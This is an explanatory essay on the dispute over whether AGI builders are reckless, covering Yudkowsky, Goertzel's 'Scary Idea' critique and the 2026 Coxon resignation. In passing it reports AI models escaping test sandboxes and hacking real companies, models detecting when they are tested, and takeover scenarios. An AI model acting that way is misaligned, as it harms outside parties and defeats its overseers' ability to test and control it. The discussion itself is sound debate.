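# Are AGI researchers dangerously irresponsible? The charge, the defence, and the dispute over the "Scary Idea"

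## How the dispute began and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the full range of intellectual work humans do. Researchers have pursued it under that name since the 2000s, at first in a handful of small projects and now inside the largest AI companies. For most of that time, other people have accused them of recklessness. The accusers argue that an AGI might wipe out humanity, and that anyone who builds one without knowing how to make it safe is risking other people's lives. Many of the researchers think the danger is speculative or manageable, and some resent the charge.

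Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel did much to set the terms of the dispute. Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent decades running companies and projects that aim to build AGI. In October 2010 he published a blog post arguing against what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. By then the two men had known each other for about a decade, and the Institute had helped fund Goertzel's AGI project.

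### A visit to Webmind

In 2000 Yudkowsky, who was about twenty, visited Goertzel's company Webmind in New York. Webmind was trying to build AGI alongside its commercial products and at some point employed more than 120 people, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky came to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think much harder about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was designing to create AGI himself. Goertzel calls this a contradiction and thinks Yudkowsky has never resolved it.

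Goertzel wrote that account twenty-five years later, but sources from the time support the half about Flare. On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan to reach the Singularity (roughly, the point at which smarter-than-human minds take over technological progress) through open-source AI, with 2010 as the target date. That plan, *The Plan to Singularity*, already includes a section on Flare. Yudkowsky was preparing to build the kind of self-modifying system that he would later call lethal. When the Institute formally launched Flare in July 2001, he explained that the language would let an AI examine and tinker with its own source code, as KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) reported.

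The half about stopping is less clear. In a mailing-list message from around October 2000, Yudkowsky described a fairly technical disagreement. Goertzel pictured an AI that would grow smarter slowly, inside an ordinary human economy, while Yudkowsky expected a much faster rise. He hoped to change Goertzel's mind, or at least get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for the fast case. This was a request for a safety margin, which is much milder than asking him to stop. Perhaps Yudkowsky said something stronger in person. In any case, Webmind ran out of money and shut down on 2 April 2001, as Goertzel recounted a week later in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001).

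### Yudkowsky's case against himself

Yudkowsky became the harshest critic of his own early plans. In September 2008 he published a series of autobiographical posts. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the argument that had convinced him in 1997 to build a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best humans in practically every intellectual field) as fast as possible.

It ran like this. Either some outcomes really are better than others, with probability $p$, or nothing matters at all. If nothing matters, building a superintelligence is worth exactly as much as not building one, so that case adds zero to the comparison:

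$$p \times (\text{value of building} - \text{value of not building}) + (1-p) \times 0$$

He concluded that only the worlds where life has meaning can affect the decision. In those worlds, humans have argued for millennia without discovering what the meaning is, so we need something smarter to find out. To the objection that the superintelligence might kill everyone, he replied that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing is right and the objection has no force. He also wanted to hurry because he feared that weapons built with nanotechnology would arrive first.

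The arithmetic in the 1997 argument is fine, but the argument rests on an unstated assumption that any mind clever enough to work out what it "should" do would be bound to do it, and that this "should" is the same thing humans mean by "right". Without that assumption, a superintelligence could be completely indifferent to people. Yudkowsky added a second complaint, that the argument was so neat he had never felt the need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" properly.

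Yudkowsky came to this view gradually. By 2001 he was already writing about how to make an AI benevolent, while still working towards building one. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realized what they would have done if anyone had made them work. "I knew I had to stop," he wrote. He thought it would be vain to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, but he also refused to excuse himself on the grounds that he had never had working code, because he had fully intended to build the AI and run it.

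He gave two reasons why it had taken six years. The first was status. Among AGI researchers, he wrote, people gain some standing from having code or funding but have very little if they admit they aren't ready to write code. The second was that he had never believed, at gut level, that the future could be lost. He thought his colleagues had the same problem, and that the prospect of being beaten by a rival felt real to them in a way that six billion deaths did not. This was a guess about other people's minds, as he partly admitted in the same passage, and his only evidence was his own case and some conversations.

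Two of those colleagues answered under the post. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, thought that anyone who solved safety before building AGI would probably lose the race and so have no influence on the AGI that mattered. This is an early version of what people now call the replaceability argument, which holds that if one developer holds back, another will build the same thing. Legg also doubted that anyone could solve safety without a concrete design to work on. Yudkowsky replied that an AI's disposition to do the right thing has to be the whole design, so safety cannot be added afterwards. Goertzel commented drily that thinking about AGI because one does not yet know enough to build it is already called theoretical AI research.

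*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Yudkowsky has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. His prediction of a Singularity by 2010 fits that pattern. Having changed his mind, he can explain from experience how someone building AI can persuade himself to do something dangerous, but that doesn't make his later forecasts correct.

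### The Institute that paid for OpenCog

It would be natural to assume that the Singularity Institute was against building AGI. It was founded to build one. Its official purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and from 2007 it spoke of developing AGI that would be safe, stable and self-modifying, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records. The same timeline has Goertzel becoming the Institute's Director of Research in September 2007. (Goertzel's own essay puts the job in the "early aughts", which is one more reason to be careful with his dates.)

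OpenCog was Goertzel's open-source AGI project, based on code from his next company, Novamente. In January 2008 the Institute began paying for one full-time engineer and one part-time developer to work on it. *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki, lists the Institute as a founding sponsor and "major contributor of funding". Google paid for eleven students to join that summer. The Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) gives the project's goal as AI "at the human level and beyond". The following year Google's *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, a listing for the same student programme, described the software as a route to "safe and beneficial" AGI.

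In the same year that Yudkowsky wrote about having had to stop, the institute he co-founded was paying people to write AGI code.

The connection was weaker than the titles suggest, though. Goertzel wrote in his 2010 post that he had never directed any of the Institute's research apart from OpenCog. The relationship faded after the Institute's leadership changed in 2009, and he gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. He was still grateful for the Institute's support, which he called instrumental in getting OpenCog started. Yet by the autumn of 2010, readers influenced by the Institute's ideas were commenting on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody.

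### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss from which humanity's prospects could never recover. The standard example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. A plague that killed a third of the world's people would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals reliably remain good for humans. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the word "Friendly" for a benevolent mind and set out to describe the design that would produce one. In *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2001) recalled an example of the opposite that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave at a meeting in 2000. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The AI could do this without hating anyone,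 because its goal leaves people out and it has the power to pursue that goal.

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that happens too fast for people to step in. The mechanism is self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better by some amount, the improved version finds a further improvement $k$ times as large, and so on. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky said that everything depends on whether $k$ stays above 1 for long enough. With $k = 0.5$, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds twice the first one. With $k = 1.5$, the tenth gain alone is about 38 times the first. The speed also depends on how long each round takes. Ten rounds at $k = 1.5$ would be a hard takeoff if they all happened over a weekend, but would give people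 a decade to notice and react if each took a year.

Alignment, the term that has mostly replaced Friendly AI, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, if a company wants a truthful chatbot but trains it on users' ratings, and users give higher marks to flattery, the chatbot may learn to flatter them. The newer term is broader because it includes non-lethal failures like this one. It is also less demanding, since an AI that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned with its user without being Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense.

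### Three claims

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating three different claims as one.

1. AGI could kill everyone (the possibility claim).
2. AGI that people build without a proof of its safety probably will kill everyone (the probability claim, which is Goertzel's "Scary Idea").
3. The people building AGI are blameworthy (the blame claim).

A "proof" that an AI is Friendly cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave. When a reader asked Yudkowsky in 2008 whether he expected certainty, he said no. He had in mind a precise statement of what Friendliness is and a mathematical proof that the AI has that property when it starts running, assuming the computer chips work as they should.

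Goertzel accepts the possibility claim but rejects the probability claim, so showing that AGI might be deadly does not answer him. In his 2010 post, he agreed that AGI is a potential existential risk and that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity. But "pointing out that something scary is possible", he wrote, is very different from showing that it is likely. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a later debate with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute from late 2011, lists the possibility among the points on which the two men agreed.

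One can also hold the blame claim without the probability claim. A commenter on Goertzel's blog told him that going ahead with AGI while "not 100% sure that it's safe" amounted to "committing the Holocaust". The comparison is grotesque, but the commenter claimed only that Goertzel could not rule out disaster, not that it was likely. Ordinary morality contains milder versions of the same thought. We blame a drunk driver even though he will probably get home without hitting anybody, because he had no business imposing that risk on other people. On this reasoning, a developer might deserve condemnation even after showing that the chance of extinction is small.

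The probability claim also does not establish blame. By his own later account, Yudkowsky in 1997 would have been building something lethal without knowing it. Whether his ignorance would have excused him is a separate question from how dangerous the machine would have been.

### Who stood accused, 2000 to 2026

- 2000–2001: Yudkowsky urges caution on Webmind, a company of a hundred or so people that goes bankrupt the next spring.
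- 2008: Goertzel chairs the programme committee of the first conference on AGI, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*. The "AGI wannabes" of Yudkowsky's posts belong to a small field of such researchers.
- 2010: Goertzel's critics turn on OpenCog, which had started two years earlier with a couple of paid developers and some students.
- 2011: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asks how likely the Institute's hard takeoff really is, in a conversation with the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn that GiveWell (2011) published. Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, takes part in the first phone call of that exchange, as Timelines Wiki notes.
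- 2023: On 29 March TIME publishes Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which names GPT-4 and its expected successor. OpenAI, their developer, is now among the accused.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The warning now covers any group anywhere that builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and Goertzel replies that his answer has hardly changed since 2010.
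- 2026: In September Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, one of the companies at the front of the field, with a warning that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported.

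## The case that building AGI now is irresponsible

One can blame AGI's builders without accepting Goertzel's "Scary Idea", so the strongest form of the charge assumes only that the chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore.

1. An AGI that goes wrong could kill everyone.
2. Nobody knows a method that reliably prevents this.
3. The people who would die have not agreed to the risk.
4. The people building AGI know all of this.
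5. Therefore they are reckless to go on, however good their intentions.

In ordinary speech, and in much criminal law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway without a good enough reason. Someone who fires a gun into a hedge, knowing that children often play behind it, is reckless even if he hits nobody. If the children never crossed his mind, he is only negligent, which most people think is less bad. So without premise 4, the builders would be negligent rather than reckless.

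The phrase "without a good enough reason" contains a further, unstated premise, that nothing justifies the risk. A developer can grant all four premises and still reject the conclusion, for example by arguing that someone worse would otherwise build AGI first. Arguing that the probability is small is a weaker defence, because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

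### What supports the premises

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, and that it would almost surely want something that kills us as a side effect. It might have another use for the oxygen in the atmosphere, or run machinery that gives off too much waste heat. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, agrees with only about half of what they say, but finds it easy to believe that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. People trying to contain one would be like a five-year-old with a clever plan to get at the ice cream, which a parent can nearly always defeat because the child doesn't know what will give the plan away.

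This argument is about superintelligence, so it supports premise 1 only if an AGI could improve itself into a superintelligence, a process AI companies now call recursive self-improvement. Anyone who doubts that this will work, or that it will be fast, has much less reason to accept premise 1.

Premise 2 has support from people inside the field. Aaron Scher of MIRI told Washington State's public affairs channel TVW that the field is aiming at AI far smarter than all humans, and "we don't know how to do that safely". MIRI has said such things for years, so agreement from Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, matters more. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He pointed to models from several developers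 that had, unprompted, hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies.

Testing may not establish that a model is safe either. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it (*Scoop*, 2026). If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

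Coxon went too far, though, when he told the New York City Council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet" (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). The Argument's reviewer points out that a chatbot asked for two plus two will answer four every time, and adds that the behaviour of current systems is perfectly predictable across wide classes of questions. Premise 2 needs only the narrower claim that nobody can vouch for a system much cleverer than its makers in situations they have never tried, and that claim is much harder to deny.

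Premise 3 is true, since no company has asked the world's population for permission. But people disagree about how much consent matters when a technology could also bring large benefits.

Premise 4 depends on what builders say about themselves. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Coxon as claiming that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but tell him privately that they are afraid. His account is hearsay, but Marks wrote under his own name that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned.

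Scher also cites survey evidence, putting the median view among AI researchers at "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone. Nolan reports that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% on a question specifically about humans losing control. Either number would be high enough to support the charge of recklessness. But the survey covered machine-learning researchers in general, not specifically those building AGI.

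### What the accusers demand

The Singularity Institute made a mild version of the charge. In 2012 Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon recommended that work on making AI safe should run ahead of work on making it more capable, so that people would know how to build a safe superhuman AI before they could build an unsafe one. Someone who took this advice could still hope to build AGI one day, and might even work on it, but would want the safety problems solved first. The argument doesn't require AGI researchers to be bad people, but it does imply that a lab racing ahead on capabilities is making things worse.

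Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI, puts more weight on consent. He has compared AI companies to people playing Russian roulette with everyone on earth without asking them. (With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of death is about 17%.) He would require developers to show a regulator that the risk is below some very low limit before going ahead, as the builder of a nuclear power station must. On this view an AI company could act responsibly, but it would need to produce evidence that no company has produced so far.

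In his 2023 TIME essay, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In their 2025 book, he and Soares ask for a worldwide ban that governments would enforce like a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, by tracking every data centre.

Many people who share Yudkowsky's worry would rather study AI as it grows more powerful and regulate it if the worst predictions start to come true. The Argument's reviewer explains Yudkowsky's impatience with them by comparing AI to an aeroplane. If you think an aeroplane has a 50-50 chance of crashing after take-off, you ground it first and then ask engineers to find out whether the problem is real.

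The comparison works well for a plane on the runway, but if the plane is still being designed, the engineers can run their tests while other people carry on designing the seats. How much warning people will get determines which case AI development resembles, and the reviewer complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue the point. They assume that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense, and that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. The reviewer doubts both assumptions without claiming to refute either, and considers the idea that a lab might suddenly reach superintelligence by accident the weakest part of the book's argument.

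The same reviewer expects the leading labs to fall well short of general superintelligence, yet thinks it outrageous that anybody is trying to build it. If Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, the reviewer argues, people would not spend much time saying that the company was probably overselling it. On this view, the companies are irresponsible for trying to build superintelligence, even if they fail.

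### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. The 27-year-old Briton had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. He had worked first at OpenAI and then, for only four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in posts quoted by Outlook Business. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By the next day the announcement had more than 115 million views, according to Axios.

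He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that no one else will act responsibly and so they must do it themselves.

In terms of the gun and the hedge, this makes many of OpenAI's staff sound negligent and Anthropic's sound reckless. On Coxon's own account, premise 4 fits Anthropic better, so the company that takes the danger more seriously faces the worse accusation. This is in some tension with his claim in the same thread that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which can't be true of all of them if many at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes. Perhaps he meant that they would agree with the statement without feeling it, which is how Yudkowsky described his younger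 self.

Coxon also attacked Anthropic's reason for racing, calling it a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack chat. He argued that anyone who tries to rush alignment ought to have extraordinary confidence that there is no better path. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries this part of the thread in Turkish. Coxon was fairly hopeful that a better path exists. He thought incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, had made it more realistic for American labs to agree on a pace. But preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", in the wording given by Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*

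Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they wanted to start a superintelligent reinforcement learning run (training in which the AI learns by trial and reward) "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". They could put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", he said, or call for different conditions. Nolan describes this as a call for other employees to follow Coxon's lead. But Coxon didn't ask them to resign in that passage, and a researcher could call for different conditions while staying in the job.

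His testimony is thin evidence of misconduct, and he has been open about that. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarizes in Greek, he said that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company can build AGI responsibly unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down together.

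He left because he thought the race would make honest people take unacceptable risks. He had no document or incident to reveal, so he was not a whistleblower in the usual sense. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months short of the six months employees must stay for their shares to vest, though he kept his shares in OpenAI.

He put the charge more bluntly at the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October. "The companies are being extremely reckless," he said, as Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. He thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. He said that this "could end in human extinction", but did not say how likely extinction was.

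### Evan Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, so part of his job is to show that premise 2 is false. He replied to Coxon within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He credited the company with "trying its best", but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve it. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, a qualification that Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* includes but many reports left out. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

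Hubinger was agreeing with Coxon about what people at Anthropic believe. He did not agree that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, and "trying its best" suggests he thinks otherwise. In effect, he grants premises 1, 2 and 4 but does not draw the conclusion. His agreement helps the accusers more than another critic's would, because he has professional reasons to say the problem is under control. His position also shows that a well-informed person can hold those premises and keep working at the company. Either he thinks something justifies the risk, or he thinks his own work reduces it.

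Some coverage overstated what Hubinger said. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him as saying that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding" a plan. He wrote "not clearly on track", which leaves open that it might be. His 10% figure is his own estimate, with no published calculation behind it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered requests for comment from the Associated Press, whose report appeared in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Within days, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said AI development needs to slow down, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

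At the October hearing, the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked company representatives to put a number on the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI didn't know the number and didn't think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that OpenAI should not train models unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that it can keep them under human control. Menin called the answer flippant, but it was a large concession because it is close to the standard that Russell wants regulators to impose. If Dwyer's standard is right, OpenAI can rebut the charge only by showing that it has such a case for the systems it is building next. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* reports that Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, said at the same hearing that the company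 welcomes "smart regulation" and that the industry has to "work relentlessly" on the science of reducing the risks. Neither Dwyer nor Graham said that anyone has a method that works for superintelligence.

### Whom the accusers blame

The accusation that AGI researchers are irresponsible could be directed at a company, the people who run it, someone on its staff, or everyone in the field. Evidence for one of these accusations often doesn't support the others.

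The clearest accusations against a company concern particular decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of them that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, drew up in the autumn of 2026. Among other things, Calvin objected that the company had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected to a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed its models' hacking of outsiders to a misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals, a letter the company later walked back. Amodei replied with his own list of decisions, which included delaying a powerful model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic could meet complaints like Calvin's by behaving better, but that would not answer Coxon's original complaint, because Coxon thought the company's safety work was sincere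 and still objected to the race.

The Argument's reviewer criticizes AI leaders for the gap between what they say and what they do. In June 2025 Altman wrote that the first step towards a good outcome is to solve the alignment problem, but the reviewer found no sign in his essay that OpenAI would do so before building superintelligence. The reviewer also blames the public, at least a little, arguing that a democratic society could forbid all this and has failed to do so only because it isn't paying attention.

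Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest. The "anyone" in their title includes careful companies, so in their view a good safety record does not excuse building a superintelligence with present methods. Yudkowsky also believes that most people working to make AI safe are pursuing an impossible goal. He is criticising their judgment, though, and a safety researcher can be badly wrong without being reckless.

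Coxon's target has shifted somewhat. In September he blamed two companies by name. By 19 November, the day after Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, he was calling AI "a political problem now, not a technical problem" and saying only political action would slow the companies down. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he still thought Anthropic should refuse on its own to pursue recursive self-improvement.

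An individual researcher is harder to judge. Marks says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and an employee controls neither. In July, more than 1,300 people at AI companies had already done roughly what Coxon was asking for by signing a letter that called for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. But a company cannot train anything without its staff, and a pretraining researcher contributes more directly to the danger than someone who tests the finished model for faults. Goertzel's critics in 2010 accused one man with a tiny project, whereas Coxon has been gentle with his former colleagues and harsher about his own position. Speaking at Stanford on 9 November, he described his stake in OpenAI as "blood money" and said he was keeping it because he liked money. People mocked him for this online, and a few days later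 he promised to give it all to AI safety organizations.

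## Goertzel's case against the "Scary Idea"

In 2010, Goertzel's critics were telling him that if OpenCog worked, it would almost certainly kill everyone. That is a much stronger claim than a charge of recklessness requires, which is only that the risk is too large to ignore. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the critics' claim, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. So he put an argument together himself and explained which parts he didn't believe.

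In the full text, which the think tank IEET republished, Goertzel defines the "Scary Idea" as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

Goertzel includes the word "involuntary" because he is a transhumanist. He would like to become something more than human himself and wouldn't call it a catastrophe if other people chose to do the same, but he objects to forcing anybody.

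He found "provably" harder to interpret, because he thought the Institute's supporters rarely explained it. His best guess was that they meant an AGI whose safety follows mathematically from assumptions that "some responsible party" finds reasonable. He wondered whether that party was the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Institute itself.

He reconstructed four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
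2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough, and may soon drift into something with little respect for ours.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

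Together, the premises imply that an AGI that hasn't been proven safe will probably rise quickly to superhuman intelligence, and that it will then probably have no reason to keep us around, since the vast majority of possible minds have none. Goertzel thought this made sense if you accept the premises, but he didn't accept them.

### Random minds and fragile values

Goertzel found the random-mind premise "reasonably plausible", though he wasn't convinced. He thought it possible that enough real-world intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would discourage a mind from squashing other sentient beings, but he was no more certain of this than of its opposite.

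Readers of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, argued about the post at length. One offered a more practical reason to expect kindness, saying that a very intelligent machine without empathy would miss out on cooperation, which can benefit both sides indefinitely. Another replied by asking how much empathy the first reader had for an *E. coli* bacterium.

This exchange draws on the economic idea of comparative advantage, that even somebody who is better than you at everything can gain by trading with you. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still pay the secretary to type and spend the time operating. Several readers pointed out that a superintelligence, unlike the surgeon, might be able to take us apart and build something better from the pieces, and would then have no economic reason to keep trading. Others mentioned human psychopaths, some of whom manage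 quite well without empathy.

Goertzel rejected the fragility premise more firmly. He thought human values were "fairly robust", arguing that they have changed a great deal over history, already take many forms, and will keep changing alongside AGI.

The readers' replies are convincing here. One said that Goertzel had mistaken the problem. The main worry is that human values are hard to get into a machine, and that programmers underestimate the difficulty and settle for crude approximations. Human societies have survived large changes in their values, but that tells us little about this problem, because humans were doing the valuing throughout. Another reader wrote that our values might be robust as a mountain is robust to weather, but not to falling into the sun. Victorian values took generations to become ours, this reader argued, while an AGI with access to a chip factory might change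 things in weeks.

Goertzel partly agreed about the difficulty. He described human values as "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and said that people mostly grasp them through experience and empathy, without being able to write them down. He concluded that an AGI would learn them best by interacting with people. That may be right, but it is also a reason to worry about whether an AGI would learn them correctly.

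### How sudden, and how bad?

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds with any confidence. He thought it was very unlikely to happen before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual.

A LessWrong reader answered Goertzel with an analogy to nuclear fission. The research took many years, but the reaction is over very quickly, and a deep knowledge of bombs would not have saved a physicist in Hiroshima. The analogy shows that gradual research can end in a sudden event. It doesn't quite refute Goertzel, because his point was that people would have notice, and physicists did see the bomb coming, though whether notice helps depends on what people do with it.

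By 2012 Goertzel had also written an article called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", which he mentioned in his debate with Luke Muehlhauser. An intelligence explosion is the growth of AI to far beyond human level through self-improvement. It is consistent to expect this and doubt that it will happen overnight. But if Goertzel thought vastly superhuman AI was likely to follow human-level AI, whether quickly or slowly, then how such an AI would treat us matters a great deal.

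Goertzel gave no estimate for that last premise, because he had no "strong sense of the probability" that a takeoff from an apparently friendly but unproven AGI would turn out well for humans. He thought it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems. One reader objected that Goertzel couldn't doubt this premise separately, because some version of it follows from the first two. If most minds are unfriendly and a near miss is not good enough, then a takeoff from an unproven design will usually end badly.

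### What doubting the premises achieves

Some made-up numbers show how far these doubts take him. Nobody in the dispute proposed them, and they are purely illustrative. Suppose that catastrophe requires a hard takeoff and also requires that the AI which takes off has bad values:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{takeoff}) \times P(\text{bad values, given takeoff})$$

If takeoff and bad values are each 90% likely, the product is 81%, and "highly likely" is a fair description. If takeoff is 30% likely and bad values are 40% likely, the product is 12%, and a person who believes those numbers has rejected the Scary Idea.

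But a 12% risk is still very high. No regulator would license an airliner with a 12% chance of killing its passengers on its first flight. To get the product below one in a thousand, both probabilities would have to be about 3%, and Goertzel never claimed to know that they were that low. He said he couldn't estimate the odds of a takeoff and had no strong sense of how one would end. That uncertainty is a good reason to deny that doom is highly likely, but it gives very little support for thinking the risk is tiny.

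The product also leaves out some dangers. Goertzel was "a lot more worried about nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. He was right that this risk is separate from the Scary Idea, but it still adds to the total risk of building AGI.

A LessWrong reader thought that Goertzel's distinction between possible and likely missed the point, and tried to show it with an expected-value calculation. Give successful AI development a value of 1, the end of humanity a value of −1,000,000, and stopping to work on safety a value of 0. With a 1% chance of disaster, carrying on is worth

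$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx -9{,}999$$

If there is only a 1% chance that the Scary Idea is right, the chance of disaster falls to one in ten thousand. The expected value of carrying on is still about −99, which is worse than stopping.

Someone else compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. The comparison seems unfair because, as another reader answered, events with a 1% chance happen quite often, and it is prudent to plan for them when a lot is at stake.

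A better objection, also raised in the thread, is that the calculation gives stopping a value of exactly zero, as though nothing terrible could happen while careful developers paused. If careless developers carry on, that pause might leave the chance of extinction unchanged or even raise it. Goertzel would have added that AGI might protect humanity from the dangers of other technologies. If both stopping and continuing could lead to disaster, multiplying by a million no longer settles which is better, and one has to argue about which makes disaster less likely.

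### Can anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

Goertzel also doubted that what his critics asked for was possible. Two of his weaker reasons concerned certainty. A proof about a mathematical computer can't give certainty about a physical one, he argued, since physicists sometimes revise the laws of physics. Nor could a proof rule out aliens waiting to eat us once we reach an IQ of 333. But Yudkowsky had never asked for that kind of certainty, so neither objection counts against the proof he wanted.

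A more serious difficulty is knowing what to prove. A proof that an AI will always pursue a certain goal is useful only if that goal captures what people mean by "safety", and nobody knew how to write that down precisely. Yudkowsky had proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Goertzel called it a great science-fiction idea and "incredibly infeasible". He had suggested an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, but admitted that he could neither formalize it neatly nor guarantee that it would work.

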